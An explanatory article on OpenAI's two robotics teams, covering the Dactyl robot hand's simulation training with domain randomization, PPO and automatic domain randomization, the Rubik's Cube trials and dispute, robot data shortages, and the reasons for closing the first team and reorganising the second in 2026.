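# OpenAI's Return to Robotics and Its Hiring of Robotics Experts

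## OpenAI's two robotics efforts in outline

OpenAI has formed and disbanded two robotics teams. The first began in the company's early years and lasted until 2020, when OpenAI ended the research and moved the staff to other projects. In 2024 OpenAI began to build a second team, at first to train models for other firms' robots and later to design its own. During 2026 it recruited robotics engineers heavily, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would build a humanoid robot. On 13 November, Shao (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had broken up the second team and moved it into two larger groups. OpenAI confirmed the report and said it remained committed to general-purpose robots.

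| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI, newly founded, names a household robot as a research goal |
| October 2019 | The first team shows a robot hand that can work a Rubik's Cube |
| October 2020 | OpenAI decides to stop robotics research |
| July 2021 | The closure becomes public |
| February 2024 | OpenAI agrees to develop models for the humanoids of Figure, a start-up |
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI starts a second team, and confirms it at the end of May |
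| January 2025 | OpenAI advertises its first jobs in robot hardware |
| February 2025 | Figure ends the partnership |
| 31 May or 1 June 2026 | Altman announces hiring under the name OpenAI Robotics |
| By 3 September 2026 | Altman has confirmed that OpenAI is making a humanoid |
| 13 November 2026 | Fortune reports, and OpenAI confirms, the end of the separate team |

### Why the dates differ

Accounts date the first closure to either 2020 or 2021, mostly because the news came out months after the decision. OpenAI's cofounder Wojciech Zaremba revealed the closure on a podcast, and the wider public learned of it in July 2021 from VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had made the decision "last October", meaning October 2020. The Robot Report, a trade publication, nonetheless dates the shutdown itself to July 2021. *OpenAI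 Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (Cross, 2026) also gives 2021, while *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) gives both years. The company's own statement is the best evidence available, so 2020 is the right year.

The start of the second team is harder to date, because the team's character changed as it grew. Forbes first reported on the team on 30 May 2024, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI relaunches robotics unit four years after shutting it down* (2024) reported OpenAI's confirmation a day later. The team was then about two months old and very small. OpenAI told applicants in its advertisement that they would be among the team's first members, according to the part of the Forbes report that OODA Loop reproduces. The team was to train models for robots that other companies made.

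The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the rebuilding from January 2025 instead. VentureBeat's *OpenAI has begun building out its robotics team* reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, whom OpenAI had hired to lead robotics and consumer hardware, announced the company's first hardware jobs in robotics that month. January 2025 is therefore a reasonable date for when OpenAI took up robot bodies as well as robot software, but a team already existed by then.

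The latest of the starting dates is that of Altman's hiring post, which named the team OpenAI Robotics. Ticong (2026), in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, covered the post on 31 May 2026, while others give 1 June, a difference that time zones would explain. In the Chinese business press, 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, counted 166 days from the post to the Fortune report and described the team as newly founded. That count covers only the time the team had its new name. Counted from spring 2024, the team lasted more than two and a half years, and Altman wrote in the post that it had evolved over the previous year out of OpenAI's research on simulating the world.

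### What a robotics project has to build

Suppose a robot has to fold a crumpled towel on a table. Its body consists of a frame, arms, and hands or grippers. An actuator moves each joint, and is usually a motor with gears, sensors and electronics. The robot also has sensors for its surroundings, such as cameras to locate the towel and touch or force sensors in the fingers, which can detect whether they hold one layer of cloth or two. In January 2025, OpenAI advertised jobs covering these parts, including one for an electrical engineer to help design its robots' sensors and another for a mechanical engineer to create their "gears, actuators, motors and linkages".

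Above the hardware runs a layer of fast low-level control. Hundreds or thousands of times a second, a short program compares the angle of each joint with the angle it ought to have and corrects the difference. A common form of the rule is

torque = *k* × (target angle − measured angle) − *d* × joint speed

where torque is the turning force the motor applies and *k* and *d* are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term pulls the joint towards its target as a spring would. The second brakes it, so that the arm does not overshoot and swing. Nothing in this rule concerns towels. It only carries out targets that come from somewhere else.

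The targets come from the policy, the learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. For the towel, the policy takes in camera images and joint angles and puts out new targets, perhaps ten or fifty times a second. Finding a corner, pinching it, and recovering when the cloth slips all depend on the policy. Because the controllers are a separate layer, the policy can be fairly slow, as long as they keep the arm steady between targets.

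Engineers can obtain a policy from different kinds of model. A vision-language-action model is trained on robot data, takes images and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and outputs robot movements. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is a large model built for language, code and images, not specifically for robots. OpenAI attributed the reorganisation of November 2026 to its finding that general-purpose models can control robots directly.

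### Where the training data comes from

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet. Robots have no comparable source of data, because a robot policy needs to learn which motor commands go with which images, and hardly anyone had reason to record the two together. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, whereas the largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. Developers try to fill the gap with simulation, human demonstrations and video.

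A policy for folding towels can learn in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward for success, such as one point whenever the corners of the simulated towel meet. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once without breaking. The developers then attempt sim-to-real transfer, which means running the simulator-trained policy on a physical robot. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, considers this workable for robots that fly or walk but notoriously unreliable for robots that handle things. Grasping depends on shifting contacts, slight deformations and friction that varies with microscopic features of a surface, all of which are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Transfer is also hard for tasks involving cloth, because cloth bends everywhere at once.

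One answer to this is domain randomization, which means varying a simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy also copes with the real world. Between trials, the simulated towel might change from stiff to limp, the table from slippery to rough, and the light from bright to dim. A policy that succeeds across all these variants is more likely to handle a real towel, which is in effect one more variant. OpenAI's first team trained its Rubik's Cube hand this way. The method helps when the real friction or stiffness lies within the simulated range, but much less if the simulator gets the behaviour of cloth wrong at every setting. Developers still have to check the simulation against the real world, a need that *Teach and Grow* (2026) lists alongside the advantages of simulated data.

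Human demonstrations avoid the problem because the towel and the robot are both real. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. The operator uses the robot to fold the towel many times while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. Imitation learning then trains a policy to reproduce the recorded demonstrations.

Teleoperation produces exactly the right kind of data, but it is expensive. According to *World models for robotics*, it takes costly hardware, skilled operators and floor space, and a company can record only as many demonstrations at once as it has robots. The quality also varies. *RDGen* (2026) mentions jitter, delay, hesitation and corrective movements by the operators, all of which a policy may learn to copy. According to *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), Diffusion Policy, a well-known imitation method, still needs around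 a hundred demonstrations for each task, and hundreds of demonstrations with one object do not prepare a robot for other objects of the same type. For example, a robot that has practised on one bath towel may fail with a tea towel.

Goldberg's figure of one year is out of date. According to The Robot Report in April 2026, the start-up Generalist AI trained a model on half a million hours of real-world data. That is about 57 years, and Goldberg's 100,000 years is still some 1,750 times larger. At least some of the data is also of a different kind, since *World models for robotics* lists Generalist among the companies that use UMI, a hand-held gripper that lets people record movements without a robot. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared robotics "No Longer Limited By Data" when Generalist had collected 270,000 hours. In support,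 it shows that the company's models make smaller errors in predicting the next recorded action as the data grows, and that the errors fall in a regular way. This is encouraging, but a model can predict recorded actions well and still fail at the physical task.

Video is by far the most plentiful source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, including many videos of people folding laundry. But *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) stresses that a video of someone folding a towel contains no commands for a robot's joints. A human hand also differs from a gripper in shape and strength. Video reveals little about force and contact, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026). A viewer can't see how hard the fingers squeeze the towel. Recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat image is itself a research problem, which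 Goldberg did not expect anyone to solve in the foreseeable future.

Researchers have still found ways to use video, and the survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes four. Some methods infer a hidden code for what changed between consecutive frames and treat it as a stand-in for an action. Others extract cues from the flat image, and still others reconstruct the scene and its movement in three dimensions. The fourth approach matters most for OpenAI's history because the company's second robotics team grew out of this kind of work. It trains a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene, often as video and sometimes given an action. Shown a hand lifting one corner of a towel, a good world model predicts how the rest will hang. Such a model has learned something about cloth, but the survey lists connecting that knowledge to a particular robot's motors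 among the field's open problems.

Goldberg himself favours another source, data recorded by robots already doing paid work, though a company without robots in service cannot start with it. He has a stake in the argument because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which gathered 22 years of data in four years from parcel-sorting machines.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of the first team's work is public, so outsiders can study both its methods and its failures. A 2021 VentureBeat report lists simulation software released in 2017, a system from the same year that could learn a new task from a single demonstration, a set of simulated robot environments from 2018, and the Rubik's Cube research of 2019. The best version of the robotic hand used in that research solved the cube only about 20% to 60% of the time.

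The evidence on the second team comes mostly from interviews, job listings and press reports, none of which provides a success rate. Altman's remarks are first-hand, but they concern plans, including a first public demonstration in 2027. *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* (Koetsier, 2026) and *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) are both based on what Altman said the company was making.

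Job listings are more specific, and OpenAI writes them itself. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Sensors* describes a job coordinating the development of robot sensors from requirements through to manufacturing, which suggests that the company intended to produce hardware as well as experiment with it. However, a listing does not show whether anyone was hired, and it can stay up after the team has gone. 宋 found robotics posts still on OpenAI's careers page after the separate team had ended. Counts of listings are unreliable for the same reason. Cross counted 27 open robotics roles in September 2026. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that in November the OpenAI engineer David Schnurr pointed to 15 as a sign that the work continued. OpenAI may have filled or withdrawn the other twelve, or the two counts may have used different rules.

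Nearly everything known about the inside of the project comes from press reports, many of which repeat one another. For example, the figure of roughly 100 data collectors at a laboratory in San Francisco comes from a Business Insider investigation in January 2026. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) repeats the figure in November without adding a second investigation. Fortune's report on the reorganisation is better supported because OpenAI confirmed the facts, but its account of the reasons relies mainly on a company spokesperson.

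## Training a robot hand in simulation, 2016 to 2019

In June 2016, about six months after its founding, OpenAI published a list of technical goals by Altman and three other founders. OpenAI planned to buy a robot, rather than build one, and get it to do basic housework (OpenAI, 2016). Techniques for particular chores already existed, but the founders hoped that learning algorithms would become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. They also thought robotics was a good testbed for AI research in general. A month later, Keay (2016) reported in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI is turning warehouse bots from Fetch Robotics* that OpenAI was teaching warehouse robots to do household chores.

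The 2016 goals also relied on Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated tasks. In a Gym task, a program receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, so researchers can try the same algorithm on many problems. OpenAI planned to measure its progress by how well a single program did across Gym tasks in games, robotics and language. In 2017 it added Roboschool, free software for simulating robots within Gym. Later Gym tasks included a simulated copy of the robot hand the team used in its best-known work.

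That work began in May 2017, when the team set out to make a human-like hand solve a Rubik's Cube. Although this task has little to do with housework, OpenAI argued that complex manipulation would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. In their slides *Learning Dexterity*, Paino, Petron and colleagues (2019) called the human hand "a universal end-effector", meaning a tool at the end of an arm that suits any job. They also asked whether a complex policy trained only in simulation could run on a real robot.

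The dates in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) give an idea of how hard it was to move from simulation to a physical hand. A simulated hand solved the cube in July 2017, two months into the project. By July 2018, the physical hand could turn only a solid block, and it first solved a cube in 2019. Nearly all of the project's two and a half years therefore went into that move.

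### The hand and its simulator

The team used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand on sale since 2005. It has 24 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement, compared with seven for a typical robot arm. Twenty motors in its base pull tendons that bend the fingers. Few people had put the hand to practical use, which *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) attributed to the difficulty of controlling such a complex hand.

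OpenAI called its hand-control system Dactyl. The hand sat in a cage with an object on its palm. Sixteen tracking cameras followed small lights on the fingertips, and three ordinary cameras filmed the object. Every 80 milliseconds the policy set how far each joint should move from its current angle, and a much faster low-level controller carried out the movement.

The fingertips also contained touch sensors, which the team did not use. The sensors' readings varied with air pressure and temperature as well as force, and nobody knew how to reproduce that in a simulator. According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), a few sensors that the simulator could imitate generally worked better than many that it couldn't.

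The simulator was MuJoCo, a program that computes how rigid bodies move and collide. The team recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand and adjusted 264 values in the simulator until the simulated fingers moved in nearly the same way. Large errors remained because a rigid-body simulator can't model how rubber fingertips squash or tendons stretch.

### How the policy learned to turn a block

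In the 2018 experiments, the hand had to turn a block to a target orientation. Once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the policy received a new target. A simulated trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or reached 50 targets in a row.

The reward at each step was

reward = *d*(before) − *d*(after)

where *d* is the angle in radians between the block's orientation and the target. The policy received another 5 points for reaching the target and lost 20 for dropping the block. Suppose the block starts 1.5 radians away and ends 0.3 away. The step rewards then add up to 1.2 by whatever route the block got there, because any backward turn subtracts what the next forward turn adds. A policy therefore can't collect points by rocking the block to and fro. A drop costs as much as the bonuses for four targets, so careless speed doesn't pay either.

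The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. For each action, PPO estimates the advantage *A*, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the policy's average action in that situation. It then adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

min(*q* × *A*, clip(*q*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*)

where *q* is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds *q* between 0.8 and 1.2. Say the policy bent the thumb in a certain way with probability 0.10, and this went well. PPO gains by raising the probability to 0.12, but nothing by going further. The limit keeps a few lucky trials from changing the policy too much at once. After each adjustment the simulated hands collect new experience and the process repeats.

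The estimate of *A* depends on a second neural network, which predicts future rewards and is used only during training. Andrychowicz and colleagues could therefore give that network exact information from the simulator, such as the speed of every joint, which they could not measure reliably on the real hand. The policy received only the fingertip positions, the block's position and the rotation still needed to reach the target.

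The policy also had a memory. It was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries numbers forward from one step to the next. The first few pushes reveal how heavy the block is and how quickly a finger responds, which a single observation doesn't. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could use these numbers to tell whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80% accuracy. On the real hand, policies without memory made a median of 3 to 3.5 turns before failing, compared with 13 for the policy with memory. The researchers ran these tests at different times on a hand that kept breaking, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

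### What randomization contributed

At the start of each trial, the simulator randomly chose new physical values. The block's size varied by up to 5% either way, friction by up to 30%, and the weights of the block and the hand's parts by up to 50%. The team also added faults that the real equipment had and MuJoCo lacked, such as delayed motors, slack in the tendons and tracking lights that disappeared for a second. They applied small random forces to the block to account for anything else the simulator left out.

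A separate network estimated the block's position and orientation from the three ordinary cameras. It learned only from computer-generated pictures with random colours, lighting and camera positions.

Randomizing the simulation slowed learning. Without randomization, a policy learned the task from about three years of simulated practice, which took an hour and a half on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics chips. With full randomization, it needed about a hundred years of practice, which took 50 hours of computing.

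Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies with one group of randomizations left out at a time to find out which groups mattered, then tested each policy ten times on the real hand. The scores are the number of successful turns in a row, up to 50.

| Randomization during training | Source of the block's position | Median | Worst and best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Tracking lights | 13 | 1 and 50 |
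| All except sensor noise | Tracking lights | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| All except physical values | Tracking lights | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| All except added faults and forces | Tracking lights | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| None | Tracking lights | 0 | 0 and 6 |
| All | Ordinary cameras | 11.5 | 1 and 46 |
| All except sensor noise | Ordinary cameras | 3.5 | 0 and 20 |

The researchers alternated the trials for the first five rows so that wear on the hand would affect every policy equally. The contrast between 13 and 0 is therefore good evidence that transfer depended on randomization. But the fully randomized policy had a median of 50 in simulation, so it still lost most of its ability on the real hand. It was also unreliable, with a very wide spread between its best and worst trials.

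Mechanical problems had a large effect too. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and a policy trained with that joint locked reached a median of 28.5 turns. After further training on an eight-sided prism, the block policy reached a median of 5. The hand never managed more than a few turns with a ball, perhaps because the simulator had not varied how things roll. At one point, an engineer kept getting better results than colleagues with the same policy because the engineer's faster laptop hid a timing bug.

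MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) concluded that the hand was still far too clumsy for a factory or warehouse. The figures above support this, but they were interesting because they showed that a policy with no real-world practice worked at all.

### Automatic domain randomization

The 2018 method depended on months of setting ranges by hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues reran the old block policy on their updated equipment, and its average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0. They presumed that changes to the hand and the simulation were responsible. If so, someone would have to retune the ranges after every major repair or upgrade.

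Their solution was automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the ranges during training as the policy improves. For the control policy it works as follows:

1. Every parameter starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. In about half of the rounds, the simulator draws all parameters at random from their current ranges, and the policy practises.
3. In the other half, the program picks one parameter and sets it to the lower or upper end of its range. It draws the rest as usual and records how many goals the policy reaches.
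4. After 240 such results for one end of one range, the program takes their average. If the average is at least 20 goals, that end moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the end moves inward by 0.02. Anything in between leaves it where it is.
5. The program clears the 240 results and starts collecting again.

The policy also learns from the test rounds, so the team didn't waste them.

The size of the Rubik's Cube makes a convenient example. The simulator computes it as

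size = 57 mm × e^(0.15λ)

where λ is the number that ADR adjusts. At first both ends of the range are at λ = 0, so every simulated cube measures 57 mm. Suppose the policy averages 23 goals over 240 test rounds at the upper end. The upper end moves to λ = 0.02, and cubes can now measure up to 57.17 mm. If the next 240 rounds with the largest cube average 14 goals, the range stays as it is while the policy goes on practising. If a later batch averages 21, the limit rises to λ = 0.04, or 57.34 mm. An average of 9 at that point would bring it back to 57.17 mm.

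By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 49 to 66 mm, which corresponds to λ between about −1 and 1, or about fifty steps in each direction. Each step takes 240 test rounds, so ADR must have run at least 12,000 rounds for each end of this range. In the block task, the 2018 team had let the block's size vary by 5%, while ADR reached about 16%. Simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared by the end, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

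Widening the range gradually also made learning faster. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on a wide range from the start, the policies learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further. The researchers suspected that if the task were hard enough, such a policy would never succeed often enough to learn anything.

ADR can only vary what the simulator contains. To cover effects that nobody had modelled, the team added neural networks with random weights that disturbed the hand's movements and pushed on the cube. Each trial used a new random network. In simulation tests, random networks worked better than training an opponent to disrupt the policy, probably because they produced more varied disturbances.

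Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall breadth of the randomization as

*H* = (1/*n*) × Σ log(upper end − lower end)

where *n* is the number of parameters and the sum runs over all of them. *H* is thus the average logarithm of the widths, and a higher value means wider ranges. On the block task, policies with a higher *H* did better on the real hand. After about two weeks of training, an ADR policy reached a median of 11.5 turns, while one with the old hand-set ranges reached 1.

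That comparison somewhat overstates ADR's advantage, because the team had not retuned the old ranges for the new equipment. It mainly shows how much manual work ADR saves. The longest-trained ADR policy is better evidence that the method can also improve performance. It reached a median of 42, compared with 13 for the carefully tuned 2018 policy, though it also had much more computing power and a more accurate simulated hand.

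### The Rubik's Cube trials

A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, calculated the sequence of moves to solve the puzzle, so the policy just had to carry them out. The hand needed only two skills to turn any face: flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top and rotating the top face by 90 degrees.

This was physically much harder than turning a block, because a face of a real cube jams if the one beside it is slightly out of line. The simulated cube had 26 pieces and 66 degrees of freedom. The team matched it only roughly to a real one and relied on ADR to compensate for the differences.

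Cameras always tracked the cube's position and orientation. In most trials, sensors inside a Giiker cube, an electronic Rubik's Cube, measured the angles of its faces. The team had replaced the original sensors to measure these angles to within about 5 degrees. In the other trials, cameras also measured the face angles, using an ordinary cube with a corner cut from each centre sticker so that images could show which way each face had turned.

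Training took several months, mostly on 64 graphics chips and more than 29,000 processor cores, and amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team then ran ten trials with each policy, using the same randomly chosen scramble every time. For convenience, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which takes the same movements as solving it. The full sequence had 43 moves (26 face rotations and 17 flips). A trial ended in failure if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one move.

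| Policy | Source of the face angles | Average moves | Trials reaching half the sequence | Trials completing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best ADR policy, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
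| Best ADR policy, months | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's published success rates, 60% for a scramble that needs 15 face rotations and 20% for one that needs 26, come from the fourth row. These figures are very rough because each is based on only ten trials. At 26 rotations, two trials succeeded and a third failed on the last move. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate there is about 3% to 56%. However, 26 rotations is the most any cube can require, and almost every scramble needs fewer.

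### Gloves, tied fingers and a stuffed giraffe

The team also interfered with the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together with straps, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. None of this had occurred in training. The hand still completed several flips and rotations under every condition, though OpenAI acknowledged that it performed below its peak. The researchers kept no count, so the size of the drop is unknown. The tests still make it unlikely that the policy depended on one exact set of conditions.

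Akkaya and colleagues had a more ambitious explanation for this robustness. A network of limited size can't memorise a separate solution for every simulated world, so they argued that training on sufficiently varied worlds should produce a policy that works out the physics of its surroundings as it acts and adjusts to them. They called this emergent meta-learning.

The researchers tested whether the policy learned during a trial by running 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips each. The first flip took longest, and the time then fell by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds a flip. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer and then the times fell again. When they disabled a joint, failures jumped and then gradually became less common, though the hand never fully recovered. The effect of wiping the memory is the most convincing evidence,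 because only the stored information changed and the simulated world stayed the same. It supports a limited kind of learning, in which the policy adjusts to a cube's size or a broken joint but does not learn new tasks.

### The dispute over the word "solving"

Four days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's post misleading. According to Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, Marcus's main objection was that an existing algorithm, rather than the hand, had worked out the solution. Marcus also criticised the low success rate, the sensors in the cube and the lack of evidence that the skill carried over to other objects. He considered the work impressive and would have accepted a title about "manipulating" a cube.

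OpenAI said in its defence that its focus had always been manipulation. It named Kociemba's algorithm and gave the success rates in its post, and explained in a footnote that the team had concentrated on what was still difficult for machines, "perception and dexterous manipulation". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*. The same article quotes Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, who found the research interesting but its publicity "weapons-grade".

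OpenAI has the better argument about the choice of moves. Software had been solving the puzzle for years, so training a system to find the solution again would have added little to robotics. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, likewise described the project as one about controlling a hand. Still, many readers would take "solving" to include finding the solution, and OpenAI's title did not rule out that reading.

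The objection about sensors is stronger, because OpenAI had claimed perception as well as manipulation. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, replied that the team also had weaker results without sensors. Marcus then said that the success rate on a full scramble without sensors was zero, and Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The published trials support Marcus, since none of the ten camera-only attempts finished the sequence. Zaremba may have had other attempts in mind, but Wiltz reports no further explanation.

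Marcus's point about other objects matters most because OpenAI had set out to build a household robot. The team had trained separate policies for the block and the cube, and even the eight-sided prism had needed extra training. Thirteen thousand years of simulated training had taught the hand two movements with the cube. ADR made it easier to prepare a simulation for a new object, but someone still had to build that simulation and pay for the training.

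### The team's last papers

One of the team's last papers, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (January 2021), addressed the problem of training a policy to handle a wide range of tasks. Two policies play a game with simulated objects on a table. One moves the objects into a new arrangement, and the other has to reproduce it from the same starting position. Because the first policy earns a reward when the second fails, the tasks get harder without a person designing them. The second policy learned to handle objects and arrangements it had not seen in training, but only in simulation. OpenAI had already decided to stop its robotics research when the paper came out.

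In 2025 and 2026, researchers still train robot hands by reinforcement learning in randomized simulators, as OpenAI did. They also use imitation learning, which needs less practice and gives more natural movements, according to *The Role of Touch* (2025).

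## Why the first team was closed

OpenAI made no announcement when it decided to stop robotics research in October 2020. The news came out on 3 June 2021 in *What Could Make AI Conscious?* (Biewald, 2021), an interview with Zaremba for Gradient Dissent, a podcast of the software company Weights & Biases. When Biewald asked why he had chosen to work on robotics, Zaremba replied that he had recently disbanded the team. The answer clearly surprised Biewald, even though his company had worked with Zaremba's team for a long time. VentureBeat reported the story about six weeks later and obtained a statement from OpenAI.

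Zaremba said OpenAI closed the team because robotics had too little data and the company had found a faster route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any task a human can. He also said that a robotics company in the same position would probably have carried on, so the lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

### The shortage of robot data

According to the transcript of Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*, Zaremba thought that OpenAI's learning methods worked extremely well in data-rich fields, and that robotics wasn't one of them. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning on data its robots generated.

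Robots collect data slowly compared with the amount of text used to train a language model. A robot that never stops logs 8,760 hours a year. One that works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, logs 2,000, and even that is optimistic for a hand that kept breaking. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it was developing at the time, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its 2020 paper. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 15 million hours to read that much text, which is roughly 225 billion words.

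The hand's policy chose a movement every 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 times a second, so its movements can also be counted and compared with tokens.

| Source of experience | Hours | Movements or tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, working hours only, for a year | 2,000 | 90 million movements |
| One robot, running non-stop for a year | 8,760 | 394 million movements |
| GPT-3's training text | 15 million (reading time) | 300 billion tokens |
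| The Rubik's Cube hand's simulated training | 114 million | 5.1 trillion movements |

A single robot would have to run non-stop for about 760 years to make as many movements as the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on. If it ran only during working hours, it would need more than 3,000 years. No laboratory in 2020 could have collected that much data with a few robots.

The last row complicates the argument, because the hand's 13,000 years of simulated practice contain about 17 times as many movements as GPT-3 had training tokens. The team could produce plenty of experience, but nearly all of it involved one hand and one cube, while GPT-3's text came from many people writing about almost everything. Robotics lacked varied experience of the real world, which more simulation of the same cube couldn't supply.

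We can't work out from the table how many robot hours would have matched GPT-3's training, because a movement isn't equivalent to a token. A finger barely moves in 80 milliseconds, so neighbouring movements largely repeat each other, but the camera images that go with a single movement contain far more raw data than a token. The true ratio could be much higher or lower than these figures suggest.

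Zaremba saw two possible solutions. Someone might find a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or developers might first build video models as powerful as the text models of the day. He thought a model that really understood video would be much easier to train to handle objects.

Video was a problem because it required so much computing. GPT-3 chose each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so 16 bits could identify one. A colour image of only 200 by 200 pixels takes 960,000 bits before compression, and a video model has to process several such images at a time. Zaremba also expected these models to be so large that they would be hard to run in real time. He thought robotics had several unsolved problems at once, and he preferred fields with only one or two.

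### A faster route to general AI

Zaremba's second reason concerned pre-training, the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model reads a text and at every point assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training then reduces the loss

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*

where *n* is the number of tokens, *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. Suppose the text reads "she folded the towel" and the model gave "towel" a probability of 0.25. For that word, −log *p* is 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the figure falls to 0.69, and the loss is the average of these figures over all the tokens.

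When a language model learns from text, the next word is the right answer at every step, and nobody has to build a simulator or design a reward. Reinforcement learning gives weaker guidance. The robot hand's policy received a reward that measured how well a movement had gone, but did not identify the best movement.

Zaremba estimated that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", after which developers could apply other techniques. The figure is rhetorical, since he described no measurement behind it. He meant that OpenAI could gain far more general ability with the same resources by training on text. He still believed "quite strongly" in the robotics team's approach, but thought it lacked some components needed for AGI.

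OpenAI's spokesperson instead emphasized to VentureBeat that the company was making faster progress in reinforcement learning research with human feedback. In this method, people judge a model's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two summaries, and the model learns to produce outputs that people would prefer. OpenAI could therefore keep studying reinforcement learning using language models instead of robots.

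This removed one of the original reasons for having a robotics team. In 2016 the founders wanted a household robot, but they also valued robotics as a testbed for AI in general. Bob McGrew, who worked on the hand and later became OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had no commercial motive for its robotics and pursued it as a demonstration of machine learning. By 2020, language models were a better demonstration and a cheaper testbed.

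VentureBeat suspected that money also mattered. Robotics is expensive, and it cited Rethink Robotics, which had shut down after failing to find a buyer, and Honda, which had retired its Asimo humanoid after more than a decade of development. GPT-3, by contrast, already had commercial uses. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and obtained an exclusive licence to the model in late 2020, and by 2021 more than 300 applications were using it. VentureBeat's inference is plausible, but neither Zaremba nor the spokesperson gave cost as a reason.

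### Altman's version

Altman explained the closure in an early 2024 interview with Bill Gates, quoted by Fortune (2024). He said that OpenAI had started on robots "too early" and that the team was dealing with "bad simulators and breaking tendons", which distracted the company from its other work. OpenAI gradually concluded that it needed intelligence first and could then adapt it to the physical world.

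Altman later explained the decision as a matter of priorities, in an interview with Morse (2026), *How to Start a Startup*, for an episode of the podcast Relentless dated 25 July 2026. According to a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, Altman described a choice that OpenAI had faced several times. It gave up robotics when GPT-3 was starting, and later gave up its video generator Sora when coding agents took off. Altman said there was nothing wrong with Sora itself, but coding agents mattered more.

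The timing roughly fits, since OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and decided to close the team that October. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that when GPT-3 had just been trained but not yet released, the people in the room knew that "something epochal has happened", and it was fairly obvious to them that the next step was more pre-training. Altman told Morse that OpenAI by rights should not have survived 2019 and 2020, when Google had the head start. That view of its position would have given OpenAI good reason to put its people on whatever was working best.

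Zaremba's technical explanation and Altman's account of changing priorities are compatible, because the shortage of data made progress in robotics slow and expensive, and GPT-3 showed that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. The change of priorities was decisive, since Zaremba thought that a company with a different mission would have continued the robotics work.

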